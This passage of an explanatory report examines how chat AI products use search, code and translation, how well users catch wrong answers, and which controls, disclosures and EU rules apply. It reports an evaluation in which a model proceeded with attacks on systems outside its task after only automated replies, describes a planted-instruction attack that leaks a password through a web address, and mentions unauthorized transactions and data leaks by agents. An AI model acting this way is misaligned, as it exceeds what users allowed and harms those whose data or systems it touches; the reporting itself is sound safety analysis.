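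*Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) also found a problem with citations. It tested questions in eight languages and changed only the language of the document that the model should have cited. Models cited the document correctly more often when it was in the language of the question than when it was in English. Together, these results suggest that, for a Korean speaker, a search may favor the pages that a model handles less well. However, the experiments were separate and used research systems, and nobody appears to have measured the combined effect in a chat product.

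*The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) found that a commercial search-based AI product recommended different purchases depending on the language of the question. The pages it retrieved may have caused the difference, but the product returned no citations, so the researchers couldn't check this any more than a user could.

### What each leaves behind

| | Search | Code | Translation |
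|---|---|---|---|
| What remains afterwards | Cited pages, sometimes queries | The program and its output, if the product displays them | The original and the translated text |
| Who can check it fully | Someone who reads the page's language and can judge the source | Someone who reads code and knows what the data mean | Someone who knows both languages |
| What others can try | Look for an independent source | Check row counts and extreme values, or work out a few cases by hand | Translate it back, or compare answers to specific questions |
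| What such a check can miss | A falsehood that several sites repeat | A program that answers a slightly different question | A mistake that the return translation reverses |

Code leaves the most exact evidence of the three. Anyone with the same program and data can normally run it again and get the same output, whereas a repeated search may return different pages. But the fewest users can read code. Almost anyone can read a citation, though it is a weaker record of where the answer came from.

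A user who can't read the code or the other language can ask someone who can. A bilingual friend needs only the two texts to check a translation. Checking code often requires knowledge from two people. A colleague who knows Python could confirm in a minute that the shop owner's program skips blank cells, but might see nothing wrong with that, because only the owner knows that a blank means a parcel is still on its way.

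## Do people notice when the answer is wrong?

Sources, programs and back-translations protect people only if they use them to catch mistakes. Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires both the share of right answers a person accepts and the share of wrong answers they reject.

An overall acceptance rate can't replace separate rates for right and wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 answers right. A perfect judge accepts those 70 and rejects the other 30. Someone who accepts 70 answers at random will, on average, accept 21 of the 30 wrong ones.

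### Why average trust doesn't measure it

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is a belief or attitude about a system, from reliance, which is whether a person accepts its answers. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I could trust the AI tool". An average rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't show whether people believed the right answers and doubted the wrong ones.

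Trust can also change while behavior stays the same. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed 26 people the evidence for individual claims in a model's answers about research papers. They trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but the experiment found no significant difference in how much they relied on it. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a small difference. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's mathematics but used it anyway, in one case because nobody else was available at two in the morning.

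In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57. But this correlation could occur whether the extra answers they accepted were right or wrong.

### Two errors caught out of ten

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. They gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

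Of the 359 people, 121 worked alone and 238 had a chatbot based on GPT-4o that they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. It added a short explanation either way.

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. If people treated 100 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time in the same way, the result would be:

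| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 2 | 10 |

People would catch two of the ten errors but also reject seven right answers. Each puzzle has only one right answer, so anyone who rejects it ends up wrong. Accepting everything would leave 90 right answers, while judging each answer this way would leave about 85, even if people corrected both errors they caught.

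Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right. Judging each answer beats accepting everything only if

0.202 × (1 − p) > 0.073 × p

The left side is the share of answers that are wrong and rejected, and the right side is the share that are right and rejected. The condition holds only when p is below about 73%. If the model is more accurate than that, people who are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones would do better to accept every answer, and would then catch no errors.

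The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those who worked alone, even though about half of its advice was wrong. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

### How far the laboratory result applies

The calculation assumes that people would treat a model that is right 90% of the time like one that is right half the time. They might instead become less watchful as errors became rarer. Shaw and Nave gave each person only seven puzzles, too few to show how people's habits change over months of use.

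The wrong advice matched the mistake that people tend to make anyway. Those who worked alone got only 45.8% of the puzzles right, so some people who "followed" wrong advice would have given the same answer without it. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they inferred it from the final answers, so they counted a person who thought hard and still reached the tempting wrong answer as having surrendered.

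Comparing the groups gives better evidence that the chatbot changed people's answers. People with access to it got 71.0% of the puzzles right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. Both figures include puzzles for which people never consulted it, so the effect when they did consult it was probably larger.

Everyday users could catch more errors than people did in the laboratory, because they often have more at stake, know something about the subject and can check other sources. However, the laboratory puzzles contained everything needed to solve them, whereas someone who asks a chat model for 15% of France's population can't discover by thinking harder that the population figure is out of date.

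Another experiment, with 450 people, tested whether a reason to be careful helps. Some of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% for the others, and also accepted slightly more of the right advice. So people can get better at telling right advice from wrong, though even this group accepted most of the wrong advice. Because the group received both money and feedback, it's unclear which helped. Chat users may have strong reasons to want a correct answer, but they seldom find out immediately that they accepted a wrong one.

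People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and people who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to.

### What explanations and sources change

The chatbot in those experiments explained its answers but gave no sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately. They asked 308 people eight difficult questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. An answer could include a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither.

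| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks backwards because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people accept more of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

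The best combination of sources and explanations depends on how often the model is right. In the experiment, where Theta was right half the time, people did best with sources alone, answering 52.6% of the questions correctly. If they behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 69% right with sources alone and 74% with sources and an explanation. A company with such a model that wanted the highest average accuracy would include the explanation, even though it makes people miss more of the model's errors.

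Some explanations of wrong answers contained contradictions that revealed the error. For example, Theta put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People still accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself like this, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

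Irons and colleagues compared showing people evidence with showing them an AI's argument about that evidence. They asked 162 people to judge details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an AI's explanation. The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It still sometimes objected to wrong ones.

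| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Errors caught (estimated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last row follows from the two above it. If people accept a share w of the wrong answers, then

correct judgments − answers accepted = 0.3 × (1 − w) − 0.3 × w = 0.3 − 0.6w

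For the group with AI explanations, the left side is 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, so w is about 0.6 and the group caught only about 40% of the errors.

The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because the group with AI explanations made up for the errors it missed by accepting nearly all the right answers. Here too, average accuracy does not reveal poor reliance. The group with AI explanations also gave the AI that produced the answers a higher trust rating, 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 from the group with the full article.

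A chat model's statement that it has checked its answer is more like these explanations than the paragraphs, because it gives readers a verdict rather than source text they can judge for themselves. For longer answers, such as a list of threats to an animal, people judged more accurately with the full article than with an AI explanation, perhaps because short excerpts and summaries can leave out something important.

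### How often people look

Irons and colleagues left out responses from people who had not opened the supporting material, so their results describe only people who looked at the evidence. But in Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they could.

When Theta was wrong, opening a source helped, but most people who opened one still answered incorrectly. They were correct 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but did not open them. Some of that difference may exist because careful people are more likely to open links.

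How often people open links varies enormously with the setting:

- In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT on a video call and described their thinking aloud. When ChatGPT gave sources, they checked them 64% of the time.
- In the online experiment with Theta, people opened a source 26% of the time.
- In ordinary browsing, people clicked a link in Google's AI summaries on 1% of their visits to pages that had one, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025).

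Pew Research Center analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked ordinary search results on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. The 1% could be slightly too low, because the researchers repeated the searches in April to find out what the summaries cited and recorded at most three links from each. The study also covers Google's search page, not chat products, and many searches are too trivial to need checking. Still, the laboratory rates are probably a poor guide to what people do when nobody is watching or paying them.

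If people opened sources only 1% of the time, and the rates from the Theta experiment otherwise applied, they would answer correctly about 24.3% of the time when the AI was wrong. That is almost exactly the rate for people who never open a source, because readers would so rarely see the linked pages.

Some users question an answer in the chat instead. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to sort 368,644 replies to answers that contained something checkable. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. The researchers did not determine which answers were right, so this figure does not measure how often users noticed errors. It also leaves out users who read an answer and did not reply, and many of the conversations were ones people had chosen to share publicly.

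Users questioned the model much more in some conversations than in others. Among conversations with at least five such replies, the rate of questioning was about 71% or higher in the most skeptical tenth. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing. Someone fixing a computer may find out quickly that an instruction doesn't work, while a mistake in an essay can go unnoticed.

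Asking the model again is also a weak check. In the video-call study, people returned to the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

### Does visible tool use raise trust more than accuracy?

A search notice or a row of links could make an answer look well researched without helping anyone judge it. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment, found that links and citations increased people's trust in AI search even when those references were incorrect or invented.

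Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, found a similar pattern in people's preferences. Visitors to a public website asked questions, compared answers from two unnamed models that could search the web, and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers analyzed more than 12,000 votes with a formula for the chance that a user prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βd))

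Here s_A and s_B are the general strengths of the two models, d is the standardized difference in their numbers of citations, and β measures how strongly that difference is associated with the votes. For citations, β was 0.209. If two models are equally strong and d is 1, the answer with more citations wins about 55% of the time.

For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether the cited pages supported the answer. β was 0.29 for citations that supported a claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, and both correspond to a win rate of about 57%. Voters apparently gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones. These are correlations, and answers with more citations may have been better in other ways. Voters may also have preferred an answer without believing it.

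The Theta experiment shows why the claim needs to be more precise. When Theta was wrong, sources raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. That average includes people who had rejected Theta's answer and were right to feel confident, so the increase isn't clear evidence of misplaced trust. Confidence ratings and accuracy percentages also have no common unit, so it is imprecise to say that one rose more than the other.

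A fairer test is whether sources increase acceptance of wrong answers as much as acceptance of right ones. With Theta, sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, so the claim is false as a general rule. But Kim and colleagues used real, relevant and mostly accurate sources, and citations in actual products fail much more often. A link to an invented or irrelevant page can still raise trust while doing little to help readers find the mistake.

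The evidence fits together if sources affect people in two ways. A source makes the answer look more credible, whatever the page contains. It also helps people catch errors, but only if the page bears on the claim and they read and understand it. The paragraphs that Irons and colleagues displayed next to each answer worked well partly because people did not have to search a whole article for the relevant lines. When links are poor or nobody opens them, they may make the answer look more credible without helping people catch errors.

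These experiments tested links and text, not notices that a tool had run. A notice such as "Searched the web" gives users even less to check than a link. The closest comparison comes from Miroyan and colleagues, who offered Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search on a general chat site and hid the citations. In 544 comparisons, users preferred the version with search 143 times and the version without it 156 times, and the rest were ties. For simple factual questions, they preferred the version with search. This shows how search affected the answers when users couldn't see that it had run, but the researchers did not repeat the comparison with the citations visible.

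No published study appears to have tested automatic tool use separately from tool use that the user chose. A person who turns on search may trust the result more because they know why the search ran, or may inspect it more closely because they wanted a particular fact. To find out, researchers could show everyone the same mixture of right and wrong answers, vary whether a notice appeared and whether the user or the model started the tool, and count how many right and wrong answers people accepted. Calculations would need a separate test, because a user who sees that a program ran may have no page to open and no way to read the code.

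## Which controls and disclosures help users know what to rely on?

Chat products already offer controls that can make a search or a calculation more likely and its evidence easier to find.

### What users can set

Before sending a question in ChatGPT, a user can select Search from the tools menu or by typing "/". If ChatGPT answers without searching, the refresh control may offer to redo the answer with web results. When a result looks wrong, OpenAI suggests asking for another search with a specific source, date or location. This is a better follow-up than "Are you sure?" because it gives the model new text to work from.

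Some Claude users can turn web search on or off with a switch under the "+" button. According to Anthropic's *Enable and use web search*, people with the "new Claude experience" have no switch, and Claude searches when it judges that a search will help. Anthropic is rolling out this version, which combines chat with its Cowork agent, to people on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans. They can still write "Search the web" in a message or tell Claude not to search, but they now rely on the model to follow that instruction instead of on a switch.

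Switching a tool on often only permits the model to use it. *Web Search Tool*, Dartmouth College's guide to its own chat service, warns that the model may not use a tool that is turned on, and advises users to ask for it explicitly. Claude's switch works the same way. Selecting Search in ChatGPT is a stronger request, since OpenAI describes it as starting a search manually. Users can rely more on switching a tool off, because a model with no search tool can't have taken its answer from today's web. Anthropic recommends that people with free accounts turn search off when a conversation needs no current information, because searches count toward their usage limits.

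Users need to check each answer for a sign that the tool ran. Mistral's *Search the web* says that a globe icon marks answers that used web data, and that "Opened Page" appears when the model has read a link the user supplied. Gemini's Sources button is harder to interpret because its panel may list the user's own files and emails, as well as pages that are merely related to the response, according to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*. Asking Gemini is not a reliable alternative, because Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that the model can misrepresent how it cites sources or provides fresh information.

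For calculations in ChatGPT, a View Analysis link at the end of the answer opens the Python code, according to *Using Data Analysis in ChatGPT*, a guide from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs.

### Three questions, three ways to check

Suppose someone hears that soldiers have captured a country's president, as many people did in January 2026, and asks a chat model whether it is true.

1. Select Search, or write "Search the web", and put today's date in the question.
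2. Look for citations. If there are none, redo the answer with search.
3. Open a cited page, check its date and find the sentence that supports the answer.
4. Look for a second news organization that did its own reporting, since several sites can repeat one false story.

If the model denies the event and cites nothing recent, as ChatGPT did with Maduro's capture, its answer is no evidence either way.

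A spreadsheet calculation needs different steps, and the user takes the first ones before asking the question. The shop owner, for example, has five orders, two of which are still on the way.

1. Put one order on each row under plain column names, as OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* recommends, and keep unrelated tables off the sheet.
2. State the method: "A blank delivery time means the parcel hasn't arrived. Leave those out and tell me how many there are."
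3. Ask for code that prints the number of rows read, the number used, and the smallest and largest values.
4. Open the code and its output to confirm that the numbers came from there, then work out a few rows by hand.

The program should report that it read five rows and used three, with a smallest value of 2 and a largest of 4. If the largest value is 10, it counted the parcels still in transit. If it read only three rows, it missed part of the file. OpenAI warns that this can happen when a file is too large, complex or badly structured.

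ChatGPT's Python environment can't fetch anything from the web. If the owner also wants the shipping costs in euros, the exchange rate has to come from the file, a separate search or the model's memory. The rate will appear in the code as just a number, such as 0.9, and the code can run successfully even if that number is wrong, so the owner has to check it separately.

A settled fact, such as the capital of Australia, usually needs no tool, and Wu and colleagues found that forcing a search can spoil a good answer. The user can leave search on automatic and consider only whether the answer could have changed since the model's knowledge cutoff. The name of Australia's prime minister could have changed, so that question is like one about the news. When a mistake would be harmful, as with a drug dose, it is safer to consult an authoritative reference directly, whether or not the model searched.

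### What organizations can set

People who use a chat product through an employer or university may have no control over its tools. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, an administrator can disable web search for a whole workspace or for particular roles. ChatGPT then won't search even if the user asks it to or selects search manually. One "Off" setting overrides any number of "On" settings, so a lecturer can't search if their research group forbids it, even if their department allows it. The workspace setting doesn't cover third-party GPTs, which are customized versions of ChatGPT from outside the organization. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, search is off until an owner enables it.

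Such a setting may be sensible, but it leaves users relying on the model to admit that it couldn't look something up, as in OpenAI's missing-search test. They can't count on the model to do that, so an organization that disables search should tell its members that it's off.

OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a middle setting, available in some workspaces, in which searches read only pages OpenAI has already indexed or stored. This reduces the chance that an employee's query reaches an outside search company, but it makes answers harder to date. A stored page may be older than the live one, results may not include the time when OpenAI saved it, and users may see no label marking the search as offline. An answer about the population of France could cite last year's version of a page that the statistics office updated this morning, and a reader who opened the link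 would see a different figure from the one the model read. OpenAI advises against offline search for work that needs proof of what a page said at a given moment.

Offline search also protects against one kind of prompt injection. A planted instruction might tell the model to open a web address that is on the attacker's site and includes a password from the conversation. Requesting that address would send the password to the attacker. If the model can read only stored copies of pages, it never contacts the attacker's site. Browsing works this way in Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presents as a setting for people with high security needs. Since June 2026, OpenAI has been extending the mode to personal accounts, under Settings and then Security. The mode also turns off features such as Deep Research and file downloads. A stored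 page can still contain planted text, so Lockdown Mode does more to limit what an attacker can extract than to prevent the model from being misled.

OpenAI puts "Elevated Risk" labels on some features, such as internet access for its programming tool. The labels help users decide whether to turn a feature on, but they don't appear on answers produced with it.

### Approval before an action

Products ask for approval before some actions because an unwanted purchase or email may be impossible to undo, whereas a bad search usually only leads to a worse answer. When someone books a restaurant through ChatGPT, for instance, it may ask to share their name and email address with the booking service, and the user can agree once, agree for future bookings or decline.

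OpenAI gives Astra and its predecessors a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the model must stop and get the user's approval. The company tested the policy in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The table shows how often the models caused selected unwanted outcomes with and without the policy.

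| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without | GPT-5.6 Sol, with | GPT-6 Astra, without | GPT-6 Astra, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy prevented more than half of Sol's unwanted outcomes but only about an eighth of Astra's. Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, so most of the improvement between the two models came from training. OpenAI turns the policy on by default, so the "with" columns better reflect what users get, although everyday tasks are less risky than the ones tested.

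The policy worked much better on Sol's purchases than on its data leaks, and it didn't reduce Astra's leaks at all. This is probably partly because the model has to recognize when to ask. The need to ask is obvious before a purchase, but a leak can happen during a routine step, such as attaching a spreadsheet with a confidential column.

Models that ask for permission don't always wait for the user's reply. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges where making progress meant attacking systems outside the task. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognized the messages as automated.

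Requiring approval for every search would do more harm than good. Suppose a model runs 100 searches, 40 of them needless, and each takes 10 seconds. Refusing all the needless ones would save 400 seconds. But if reading and answering each request takes five seconds, the user spends 500 seconds on requests and loses 100 seconds overall, even with perfect judgment. Few users would judge perfectly, because they would have to know how good the model's memory is on each subject. Every wrong refusal would leave them with an answer from memory. Claude used to ask before it searched, but Anthropic dropped the practice with Claude 4.

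Frequent requests also become easy to ignore. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) warn of this effect, "banner blindness", in notices about AI. Someone who has clicked "Allow" for many harmless searches may click it again when the next request is to send an email. Asking permission would still make sense before a search that includes something sensitive, such as a medical condition recalled from an old conversation, because the user can't take the query back after another company has received it.

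OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool-using traffic for misbehavior.

### Labels for recalled, searched and computed

Approval comes before a tool runs, whereas most ideas for better disclosure concern what users see afterwards. These ideas exist more as partial features than as formal proposals. The most ambitious is to label each statement as recalled, searched or computed. In the France example, the 69 million would be labelled "searched" and the 10.35 million "computed".

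Mistral's globe does this for whole answers. Google offered a button that checked individual statements in a Gemini answer after the model had written it. As Google described the feature in 2024, it highlighted a statement in green if a search found similar content and in orange if it found content that was likely different. Microsoft's *Google Gemini* cites these colors as an example of the design guideline that a system should make clear how well it can do what it does. The colors didn't show where a statement had come from, and Google warned that the link it supplied was not necessarily what Gemini had used. Google's current help page on sources doesn't describe any colors.

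The evidence that such labels would help is indirect. Microsoft's page shows a design but doesn't measure whether it helps people catch more errors. Relevant links helped people reject wrong answers in the Theta experiment, but the Search Arena votes suggest that a "searched" label might also make a weak answer look better than it is.

It is also unclear what would assign the labels. Software can read the tool record and mark an answer as searched, but it can't easily tell which sentences came from the pages, because models also attach citations to claims from memory. When GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator, for example, software would have marked a population figure from memory as searched. If the model assigned the labels itself, they would be generated text, no more dependable than a model's claim that "I ran this in Python".

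An "Answered from memory" label above the reply would avoid these problems, because the software can detect with certainty when no tool ran. It would also alert users to a missing search, which is what they are worst at noticing, though it would not show whether the remembered information was right.

### Published rules and exportable records

Companies could publish their rules for when a model should use its tools. Anthropic comes closest to doing this, but it leaves out the prompts it uses when search is turned on. Published rules can help users directly. A parent who has read Claude's rule on children's medicines knows that Claude breaks it by giving a dose without checking the label. When Grok searched for Elon Musk's opinions, Willison could read its system prompt and had reason to doubt that xAI had ordered the search.

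But a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results with the confirmation policy show. Published rules also leave out the training rewards, which may affect tool use more than the rules do.

A useful exportable record of a conversation would list each query, the pages opened and when the product saved them, any code and its output, and the model that wrote the answer. OpenAI offers organizations something similar for connected apps through its Compliance API Logs Platform, which lets administrators see app usage, shared data and connected sources. The case for giving ordinary users a comparable record rests mainly on examples like Grok, whose searches outsiders could inspect.

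Such a record would have settled Wired's question about Maduro in seconds, since an empty list of queries would show that the model hadn't searched, rather than that it had searched and found nothing. The record wouldn't show whether a page influenced the answer, and few people would read it. It would also contain private details that the visible chat doesn't, such as a location or a saved memory inside a query, so users would need to check it before sharing it.

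### A missed-search rate

Companies could also report how often their models fail to search when they should:

missed-search rate = (questions that needed a search and got none) ÷ (questions that needed a search)

Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions need a search, and the model searches for 340 of these and for 200 of the other 600. It misses 60 of the 400 needed searches, a rate of 15%, but a company could also report 6% by dividing the 60 misses by all 1,000 questions. The company would also have to report the rate of needless searches, here 200 out of 600, or 33%, because a model that searched for every question would have a missed-search rate of zero.

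Cheng and colleagues have shown that researchers can count both errors in open models. OpenAI's missing-search test instead measures honesty about a missing tool. With a published rate, outsiders could also test the Tow Center's view that a skipped search on current events is a product defect.

The figure would depend on how the company defined the need for a search. If a model counts as needing one whenever it gets one answer in ten wrong, the rate will look worse than under a looser definition. An average could hide failures on breaking news among thousands of easier questions. A rate from tests before release might not hold in real use, just as OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 proved far too low.

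### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design chat products so that people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless that is obvious (Article 50(1), as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*). This duty doesn't extend to tools, as the paragraph does not mention searches, code or sources.

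According to the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, the notice is meant to help people avoid overreliance and adjust their trust. It only has to tell them that they are talking to an AI. One prominent notice before the first exchange will probably be enough in most cases, but riskier settings, such as health or financial advice, will probably need reminders. A chat product could therefore comply fully and still leave users unaware that it had answered a question about today's news from its training data.

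The guidelines' advice on agents comes closer to addressing tool use. An agent should identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, including when it relies on another AI system's output, but it only has to disclose that it is an AI. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated text in a form that software can detect, and this mark also shows only that the text is AI-generated.

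Consumer law applies alongside the AI Act. The Commission notes that EU rules already prohibit misleading actions or omissions about a product's main characteristics, and require traders to describe those characteristics before a customer is bound by a contract. It adds that a service's AI functionality may count as one of these characteristics, but does not say whether automatic search would.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act because it had reported at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026), the new obligations include assessing and reducing systemic risks, meaning risks to society as a whole. This duty to examine the service is different from a duty to label each answer. OpenAI has until January 2027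 to comply, as Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* explains.
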